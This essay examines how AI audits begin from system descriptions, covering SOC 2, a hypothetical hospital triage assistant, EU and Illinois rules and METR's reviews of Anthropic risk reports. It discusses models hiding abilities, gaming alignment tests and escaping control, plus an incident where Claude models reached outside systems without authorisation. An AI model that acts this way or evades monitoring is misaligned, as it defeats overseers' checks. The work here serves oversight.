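| Component | What METR describes |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The Amazon Web Services (AWS) products it uses, with a network diagram |
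| Software | Tools for monitoring, managing passwords, storing source code and other tasks |
| People | About 30 staff, grouped by function |
| Data | Four categories, from public information to sensitive data from collaborators |
| Procedures | Rules such as removing departing employees' access within three days |

METR carves out AWS, so Insight Assurance didn't check whether AWS protects its data centres and destroys old equipment securely. METR assumes that it does, but reviews AWS's own SOC 2 report every year.

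Management asserts, "to the best of our knowledge and belief", that the description meets the criteria and that the controls were suitably designed. Insight Assurance, the auditor, agrees in all material respects. Readers can therefore see who is responsible for each statement, which parts the auditor examined and which parts nobody examined for this report.

The description also has weaknesses. METR includes whatever "directly" supports its services and excludes whatever supports them indirectly, but this distinction is little help in borderline cases. The software table lists OpenAI only as an "AI tool", so a reader can't tell from the entry what METR uses it for or what data OpenAI receives.

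Another problem is that the auditor signed the report four and a half months after the date it covers. METR discloses that it switched its main internal service from Vivaria to Inspect Action in the meantime. But the platform described as of 1 August is already called Inspect Action and includes a Vivaria database, so readers would have to ask METR how much had changed.

The opinion covers security, so it provides no assurance that METR's evaluations measure dangerous capabilities accurately. An auditor could use the same form of report to address accuracy, but would need different criteria for the description and the controls.

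The AICPA will accept comments on its proposed trust services criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November 2026, it announced a second consultation, on how companies should describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a webcast notice, anticipates that the new trust services criteria will address AI. It also lists management's description among the parts of a SOC report that a company's use of AI may affect. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA has separately joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a certification for AI systems and agents.

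### The operational design domain

An auditor needs to know the conditions under which a system is meant to work properly, and a list of components doesn't include them. Khlaaf therefore recommends that AI developers borrow the operational design domain, a statement of those conditions, from self-driving cars. For example, a car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow.

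The car industry's version covers roads, weather and similar conditions. Khlaaf proposes five categories for AI systems in general:

- the application, such as health or law
- the users and other people involved, including those whose data the system uses
- the parts of the system through which harm could arise or spread, such as its data, model, interface and monitoring
- characteristics such as age, disability, language and race
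- assets that need protection, such as data, computing power and money

Her category for people includes the exact role of any "human in the loop". She warns that companies may add a person mainly to shift accountability, without giving them a clear job. That person might correct errors, slow the process down or take responsibility for the outcome. A nurse who has five seconds to approve each recommendation has little chance of correcting errors, though the nurse can still take responsibility for the outcome.

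Developers and auditors then consider every category when they look for hazards, including those that don't seem risky at first. For a hospital tool, the language category might prompt them to ask what happens when a patient and a nurse need an interpreter.

A system description for an AI audit needs both Khlaaf's categories and the SOC 2 criteria, which only partly overlap. SOC 2 descriptions are better for identifying subcontractors, incidents and changes, while an operational design domain is better for identifying the people and situations for which a model may be unsuitable.

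### A description of a triage assistant

Suppose a hospital buys access to a language model and builds a triage assistant for its emergency department. A nurse enters a patient's symptoms and vital signs. The software searches a database of the hospital's guidelines and sends the most relevant passages and the patient's details to the model. The model suggests an urgency level from 1 (see immediately) to 5 (can wait), and the nurse accepts or changes it.

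The table summarises the description that the hospital might give an auditor.

| Field | Hospital's entry | How the auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Suggests an urgency level; gives no diagnosis | Ask nurses what they use it for |
| Conditions of use | Adults who arrive without an ambulance; notes in English | Search the logs for children and for notes in other languages |
| Language model | Supplier, version, settings and the hospital's standing instructions | Compare the entry with the requests the software sends |
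| Retrieval database | 400 guidelines; a clinical team updates them monthly; the software selects five passages per patient | Compare a sample with the current guidelines |
| Other inputs | Nurse's notes, age, pulse, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level | Follow several patients' data from entry to the model |
| Screen | Suggested level, short reason and links to guidelines | Watch nurses use it during a shift |
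| Nurse's override | The nurse decides, but has to type a reason for changing the level | Count the changes and time how long they take |
| Responsibilities | Chief nurse for its use, IT department for the software, clinical team for the guidelines | Ask each of them whether they agree |
| Outside the boundary | How the supplier trains and runs the model; treatment after triage | Read the supplier's contract and any assurance report |
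| Failures | Nurses triage on paper during an outage; two outages last year | Compare with the IT department's incident log |
| Version and review | Version 3, 1 March; review after any major change and at least yearly | Compare with the software's change history |

The hospital might write several pages on some of these fields, but even this short version gives the auditor reasons to look at the nurses' working conditions as well as the model's answers.

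Now suppose the hospital leaves out the retrieval database. It gives the auditor 500 sample requests to test, each already containing the right guideline passages. The model suggests the correct level in 96% of cases, and the auditor reports an error rate of 4%.

The auditor tested the model correctly but did not test the software's search, which finds the right passages for only 85% of patients in the emergency department. Without those passages, the model is correct only 60% of the time. The assistant's actual accuracy is therefore 0.85 × 96% + 0.15 × 60% = 90.6%, and its error rate is 9.4%, more than twice what the auditor reported.

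If the hospital leaves out the nurse's override instead, the auditor could misjudge the risk in either direction. Among 1,000 patients, the assistant makes 94 errors. On quiet days, nurses might correct 60 of these and wrongly change 15 correct suggestions, leaving 49 errors. On busy nights, they might correct only 10 and wrongly change 5, leaving 89. An auditor who didn't know that nurses could change the level would overestimate the number of errors that reach patients, especially on quiet days, while one who assumed nurses would catch mistakes would underestimate it, especially on busy nights.

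| Part left out | Risk the auditor may miss | Test the auditor may not run |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval database | The assistant relies on an outdated guideline | Change a guideline in a test copy and see whether the suggestions change |
| Retrieval database | The software selects the wrong passages | Compare its selections with those of experienced doctors |
| Retrieval database | Somebody adds text that misdirects the model | Check who can edit the guidelines, and add a harmless instruction to a test copy |
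| Nurse's override | Nurses accept wrong suggestions when they are busy | Give them cases with known errors under realistic time pressure |
| Nurse's override | Having to type a reason discourages nurses from disagreeing | Compare the number of corrections with and without this requirement |
| Nurse's override | Nurses change correct suggestions more often for some groups | Compare their changes by patients' age, sex and language |

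A good auditor might find the database by talking to the engineers, or the override by visiting the department. The description makes these discoveries depend less on luck. It also helps the auditor plan the work, since a test of busy nurses takes much longer to arrange than a test of sample requests.

### Objections

A company that writes the system description can influence what the audit examines. Employers in New York could avoid the city's hiring law by describing their software as two tools instead of one, and a hospital could call its triage assistant a note-taking aid and barely mention the urgency level. Even an honest description may lead an auditor to examine only what it mentions.

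But a company can also steer an audit without a written description, by choosing which people and files the auditor sees. A written description at least gives the auditor specific statements to check and later readers a record of what the company claimed. The auditor could also spend a day in the emergency department before reading the description.

Chung and Badhe suggest that when a system description omits a data source or connection, the auditor should treat it as absent only if there is evidence for that. If it exists but belongs to another system, the auditor should record which one. Otherwise, the auditor should mark it as unresolved and not assume that it is safe. Similarly, Davis and colleagues report that auditors of the hiring platform Pymetrics considered it important to define "what we were not auditing".

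These safeguards depend on the auditor's access. An auditor who can visit the hospital, read its logs and reject a misleading boundary can correct a biased description, but one who receives only documents may have little to check it against.

A second problem is that many companies have no description or an outdated one. If auditors had to wait for a complete document, a company could delay an audit by not writing it. Raji and colleagues let auditors reconstruct missing documents, and the Dutch audit office also had to piece together how some algorithms worked. An auditor could start with a rough draft, correct it with the company's staff, and report whatever is still missing after a deadline.

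Outdated descriptions are more dangerous because they can look complete. In the triage example, an auditor might carefully test version 3 while nurses are already using version 4. Auditors should therefore first check that the description matches the live system before using it to choose tests.

General-purpose models are harder to describe, because people can use them for almost anything. Khlaaf argues that developers and auditors should assess the risks of each intended use separately. She compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. An auditor could then assess the hospital's triage assistant without first deciding whether the language model is safe for every other purpose.

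The reply works well for the hospital but less well for the model's developer. Someone may ask the model for help with a crime, which no developer would list as an intended use. A fault in the model can also affect thousands of products at once. Mökander and others, whose work Davis and colleagues reviewed, divide the audit of a generative AI system into audits of the model, its applications and its governance. The developer can't describe everything people will do with its model, but it can describe the versions it offers, who has access, which tools the model can use and how it monitors for misuse.

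Outsiders have also found serious problems without a system description, as in *Gender Shades* and ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. In 39.7% of the documents Davis and colleagues reviewed, end-users play a leading role in the audit, for example by reporting faults they experienced.

This is a strong objection to making a description compulsory for every audit. Such a rule would exclude the people with the least access, and a company could dismiss their findings on the grounds that they had misunderstood its system. But the objection is weak when an auditor has access and intends to give assurance. *Gender Shades* could show that the programs failed but not which part was responsible. If a patients' group found that people who needed interpreters waited longer at the hospital, an auditor with a good description could check whether the cause was the notes, the retrieved guidelines, the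 model or the nurses' changes.

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, raise a different objection, that people describe a system's operating conditions in human terms, such as roads and weather, while a machine learning model works with arrays of numbers. The conditions that people find difficult, such as fog, aren't necessarily the ones that confuse a model. They show an image-recognition model labelling street art on a building as a bus. An auditor who tests only the conditions in the description could therefore become too confident.

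For example, the triage assistant might work well in the conditions the hospital thought to list, such as adult patients and English notes, but fail when a nurse uses an unfamiliar abbreviation. Ryan and McDermid want engineers to probe the model to find where it actually works, although they are unsure how feasible this is. They still begin with conditions that people have written down, and then revise them. Their objection is therefore a good reason to update the description after testing, but not to start without one.

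### What remains unsettled

In a SOC 2 engagement, management is responsible for the system description, but Linford & Co report that the auditor often drafts it and the client then reviews the draft. This is convenient because the auditor knows the criteria, but it means the auditor gives an opinion on their own text.

One organisation may also be unable to write the whole description, because the hospital knows how its nurses work while the supplier knows how it trained the model. Only 25.9% of the documents Davis and colleagues reviewed involve outside vendors in the audit. The hospital and the supplier could each describe their own part, but somebody would still need to describe how the parts connect, including what happens when the supplier changes the model.

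**How detailed should the description be?** Chung and Badhe propose that auditors treat a detail as material if a difference in it could change a conclusion or a test result. The number of guideline passages that the triage software retrieves is probably material, and the colour of the hospital's computers is not. The rule is harder to apply to details whose effects nobody knows yet, such as the order of the passages. They leave such cases unresolved until there is evidence.

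Different readers also need different details. Insight Assurance cautions that METR's description meets the common needs of many readers and may omit things that matter to some of them. A hospital's managers might be satisfied with an average error rate, while a patient with a rare disease would want to know whether the guidelines cover that disease.

A SOC 2 auditor has to consider whether the system description omits anything important, but some accountants doubt that every auditor does this carefully. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) warns that the push for large numbers of reports may reduce their quality and objectivity. The journal also reports that some software vendors promise results in weeks or even hours. According to its article *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA planned, from June 2026, to contact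 the accountants who review other firms' SOC 2 work and give them more guidance.

Research on AI audits offers little help. Only 8.6% of the documents reviewed by Davis and colleagues assess completeness, and none assess it for connections between several AI systems. Nurses and patients might notice omissions that an accountant would miss, just as ombudsman staff and civil society groups added missing parts to the map of the Dutch welfare tool. Nurses and patients would be less likely to notice a missing database, so the hospital would also need engineers to check the description.

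**When should it expire?** A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers a single date, so it is a poor fit for software that changes every week. Chung and Badhe want each record to state which version it covers and which changes require a new evaluation. Replacing the triage assistant's language model would clearly be one such change.

Monthly guideline updates are harder to handle because a full audit every month would be too expensive. The hospital could instead run the same 200 test cases after each update and call the auditor if more than a few suggestions changed. Someone would have to decide how many changes are acceptable and add test cases when the guidelines cover new conditions.

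Some important changes would not appear in the software's records. If the hospital cut its night-shift triage nurses from four to three, every technical entry in the description would still be correct, but the nurses would have less time to notice the assistant's mistakes.

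## What do current laws and frontier AI audits start from?

Few auditors who examine AI under a law or voluntary agreement begin with a full description of the system. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring one. Other auditors start from a company's safety policy, its account of its controls, or its claim that its models pose little risk.

| Arrangement | Starting document | Who writes it | What the auditor judges |
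|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation for one system | Provider | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements |
| EU Digital Services Act | Account of the controls for each legal duty | Online platform | Whether the platform complies with each duty |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Safety framework and supporting records | AI developer | Whether the developer complies with the law's framework requirements |
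| White House accord | None named in the published deadlines | – | Not stated in the published deadlines |
| Catalogue of six audit offices | Checklist of risks and expected controls | Audit offices | Whether a public body manages the risks |
| METR's October 2026 review | Risk report | Anthropic | Whether the report justifies its conclusion |

### The EU's AI Act

Annex IV of the AI Act lists what the technical documentation for a high-risk system must contain. It starts with a general description of the system, including its intended purpose, its version, the interface people use, and any outside hardware, software or AI systems it interacts with. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must then explain how it built and tested it. Among other things, the documentation covers:

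- models and tools from other companies, and how the provider integrated them
- how the software components feed into one another
- where the training data came from and how the provider prepared it
- how people can oversee the system
- how accurate the system is for the groups it is meant for
- what tests the provider ran, with dated and signed reports

The Act classifies emergency triage systems as high-risk. A company that sold the triage assistant described above would therefore have to document the guideline database and the nurse's override, but it could not describe each hospital's staffing.

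The provider must finish the documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. The system then undergoes a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider both writes the documentation and does the assessment, with no independent auditor.

An outside organisation, called a notified body, assesses some biometric systems and some products that already need outside certification. For biometric systems, the body starts with the technical documentation but can also examine the training and test data, demand further tests or run its own. It can examine the trained model only if other reasonable methods have proved not to be enough.

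These duties do not yet apply, so there is little evidence of how complete the documentation will be. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Audits of large online platforms

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Before the auditor starts testing, the platform has to describe its internal controls for each legal duty and the benchmarks it uses to check its compliance. It also has to explain the relevant algorithms and provide a preliminary analysis of the risks.

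One duty is to offer a version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling users. A social network might explain how its engineers keep personal data out of this version. The auditor could then create accounts with different browsing histories and see whether they receive the same posts.

The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The platform must also publish the audit report but can remove confidential information.

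Starting from legal duties makes clear what the auditor has to judge, but it can split one system into many small subjects. The auditor might check separately how the platform recommends posts, selects advertisements and handles complaints, without anyone describing how a change to one affects the others.

### Illinois's annual audits

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, under SB 315. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The comparable laws in California and New York don't require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

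The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor starts from the developer's frontier AI framework, a published policy on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The developer must also provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains.

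Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. DLA Piper (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* say it covers the part of the law about frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says it covers the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls for meeting them. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied", which leaves room for judgement about minor breaches.

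How much an auditor can check depends on how precisely the developer has written its framework. If the developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons before release, the auditor can compare the test dates with the release dates. A promise to take "appropriate measures" is much harder to break.

The law has some safeguards against lenient audits. Skadden reports that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The software vendor Carahsoft adds that they can't have a financial interest in the developer. It also says that a summary and a redacted version of the audit report must be public within 30 days, and that the state's attorney general receives the report.

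### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

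The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists several that the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

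An auditor who starts promptly could therefore arrive a month before the company has standards to audit against. The auditor could use that month to study the company's systems, but Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audit.

The type of work is also unclear. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as a partnership with "independent external auditors or evaluators". An evaluator might measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, while an auditor might check whether the company followed its own rules for releasing such a model. A company that hired only one of them would lack the evidence the other provides.

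Desai (2026) criticises the accord in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece whose headline refers to a "giant loophole", and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules about who can provide it. Still, a company that can choose its own auditor, scope and timetable has considerable influence over the result.

### A checklist for public auditors

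Britain's National Audit Office and the audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway have produced a catalogue for auditing government AI. It lists the main risks at each stage of a system's life and what auditors should expect a public body to do about them. An accompanying tool helps auditors collect the evidence. Public bodies can also use the catalogue and the tool while building a system, so that they are less likely to be surprised by an audit.

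The catalogue covers governance, data, model development and evaluation before deployment, as well as change control and live monitoring, which SMACTR treats only lightly. A shared checklist makes it easier to compare public bodies and countries, but it doesn't identify the components of a particular system, so an auditor also needs a description of the system to know where to apply the checklist. For example, a hospital could show that it had checked its training data and never mention the guideline database.

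### Why audit the whole company?

Brundage and colleagues want audits of the most advanced AI to cover the whole company. They warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor who examines only part of it may make an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the company's overall risk from that part alone. The paper gives four ways this could happen:

- The auditor examines the best-known product, while the company uses a riskier model internally.
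- The company changes the model's instructions, filters or tools, so the audited version no longer matches the one in use.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous together. A model might refuse a harmful request in a chat but help with it when other software connects it to tools and has it work through many steps.
- The company protects its public product well but stores the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) insecurely. A thief could then run the model without its safeguards.

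An auditor who tests only a company's public products can miss its most capable model. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was one it called "Model 2" and used only internally.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Records of hardware use might reveal a large training run that the company hadn't mentioned. Interviews about governance could show who wrote a safety document and whether that person was under pressure to approve a release.

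An auditor would still need an inventory of all the company's systems and a description of each one. Compiling the inventory could take a lot of work at a company with many research models and versions made for particular customers.

Some of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain work if companies adopted the proposal. The paper's argument about abstraction errors doesn't depend on who carries out the audits, but this interest is relevant when judging how much auditing it recommends.

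### Four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. At higher levels, the auditor has more access and accepts less without verification. The last column gives the paper's estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | When feasible |
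|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; can query several versions of a model and read a limited set of internal documents | Most of what the company says | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of training and test logs, safety cases, computing records and interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
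| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and the right to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose a company says it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release. At AAL-1, the auditor could test one model and read the company's release policy. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat some of the company's own tests and look at the records of one release decision. At AAL-3, the auditor could follow release decisions as they happened and use computing records to look for large undisclosed training runs. At AAL-4, the auditor should be able to detect even a fairly small training run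 that the company was trying to hide.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and want the leading developers to move to AAL-2 soon. They suggest that governments might eventually need AAL-4 to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety.

The paper roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits could cost several million dollars a year, and the dates for these two levels depend on significant investment. The paper calls its descriptions of all four levels "preliminary sketches". It recommends measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would be a good test of whether the levels mean the same thing in different audits.

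### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk of its models causing a catastrophe. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that Anthropic hasn't noticed. The company also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its own use of the models.

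In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

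This difference affects how long the conclusion will hold. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited abilities, a more capable model could make the conclusion wrong even with the same safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues based the review only on the internal version of the report. They could look for gaps in the argument but had no direct way to confirm that Anthropic had described its tests and monitoring accurately. They weren't confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. The review fell short of even an AAL-1 audit by the standards of Brundage and colleagues, because an AAL-1 auditor also tests the model.

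The internal report was still more informative than the public one because it contained examples that Anthropic had withheld. These examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions.

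Starting from a company's claim can work well when the company explains its reasoning. The reviewer can then accept the conclusion but reject the argument, or find that the evidence supports neither. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined an earlier claim that AI carrying out research and development posed very low risk, and found that the company's report didn't adequately support it.

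However, a reviewer who starts from a company's claim may overlook risks that the company hasn't considered. METR has also tried starting from a risk. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote its own assessment of the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This let it examine the same danger at all four companies, whatever each had published.

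Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can properly verify companies' safety claims yet. She argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute, and that no one has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Good results on an alignment test might only mean that the model has learned to do well on such tests.

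Anthropic's eight numbered claims are a partial answer, because a reviewer can discuss them one at a time. But many depend on words such as "unlikely" and "low", and two experts with the same evidence could disagree about whether those words apply.

### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use the company's equipment, offices and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

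In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) presents the first results from METR's greater access to Anthropic, which included extensive private data. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

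METR's wider assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The report adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

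Financial auditors also reach public conclusions from private records, but they usually work to detailed standards, and regulators can inspect their work. Outsiders cannot check METR's reading of the redacted evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating an official body to oversee AI auditors. Such a body could examine the full evidence without making it public.

Assessors also need more than access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would be especially useful after a model changes, since an assessor could rerun them and compare the results.

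### Can a description keep up with weekly changes?

Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on 20 October, 97 days after that cutoff, and the systems may have changed in the meantime.

A bigger problem with annual audits is that their conclusions can stop being true before the next audit. Suppose a company changes a system every week, and each change independently has a 5% chance of invalidating the audit's main conclusion. The chance that the conclusion no longer holds is about 49% after 13 weeks and about 93% after a year.

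Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors could examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year. A new model or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor settings and behaviour that can change at any time.

Under this proposal, every finding would list the assumptions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers reach it. If an assumption stopped being true, the finding would lapse or receive a lower grade until somebody reviewed it. In aviation, organisations must similarly apply to change their certificate if they no longer meet its conditions. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change to an AI system should trigger a new review.

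The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning, the provider can avoid this by describing the planned changes in the technical documentation in advance. A lender might state, for example, that it will retrain its loan model every month on the same kinds of data and withdraw any version whose accuracy falls below a set level. The original assessment could then cover the monthly updates, but not a decision to start using applicants' social media posts.

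Anthropic tried something similar for its own claims in 2025. It argued that its conclusion about two models also applied to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This saves work if the scope is precise, but with a vague scope the company can keep relying on an old conclusion for a rather different model.

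METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and promised another review if the published version differed in ways that affected its opinion. Updating the review keeps it consistent with the report, but someone also has to notice when the report no longer matches the model.

### Describing AI agents

AI agents choose many of their own steps, so nobody can list in advance everything they will do. A company can still describe what an agent is able to do: the tools it can use, the accounts it can access, what it remembers, how much it can spend and who can stop it.

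Suppose a retailer's customer service agent can issue refunds of up to £50 per order. An auditor finds that it wrongly grants 2% of refund requests, and concludes that a customer who tricks it can gain at most £50 per order. A week later, the retailer also lets the agent change delivery addresses. The £50 limit no longer holds, because someone could persuade the agent to send another customer's £900 laptop to a new address, though the 2% figure may still be correct. If the audit had linked each conclusion to the agent's permissions, it would have been clear which conclusion to withdraw after the change.

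Descriptions of permissions can also be wrong from the start. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were being tested on their hacking skills, and they had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

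An auditor who relied on the written description of these tests would have concluded that the models couldn't reach outside systems. The auditor could have found the mistake by trying to open a website from the test environment.

Finding the incidents afterwards was much harder. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and identified three cases. Because that search missed a set of tests with internet access, Anthropic found the fourth case only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside assessor. METR's request for records therefore helped to uncover an incident before METR had examined them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

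### What event-triggered updates would require

A company that wanted to keep an audit current between full reviews would need several things:

- a description that software can compare with the live system, including its model version, instructions, tools and permissions
- a list of the conclusions that depend on each entry
- rules, agreed before the audit ends, about which changes require a new test or a full review
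- a duty to tell the auditor about planned changes and serious incidents
- someone with the authority to suspend a conclusion while the auditor investigates

Software could do much of the routine work. For example, when the retailer gave its agent a new tool, the software could automatically notify the auditor and mark the £50 conclusion as out of date. The auditor might need only a day to test the new tool, whereas repeating even an AAL-1 audit every week would cost at least $15.6 million a year at Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimated price.

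The rules for what triggers a review would need some tuning. If every change to the wording of the agent's instructions triggered one, the auditor would soon have more alerts than it could read, but if only a new model triggered one, the retailer could add dozens of tools without a review. As with the hospital's guideline updates, a fixed set of tests could cover small changes. A person would have to examine any change that gave the agent access to more money, data or accounts.

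The company would also control most of the information that triggers an update. At AAL-2, an auditor can check statistically that customers are using the audited model. But to learn about staff cuts, like those on the hospital's night shift, the auditor would have to keep interviewing employees or give them a confidential way to report changes.
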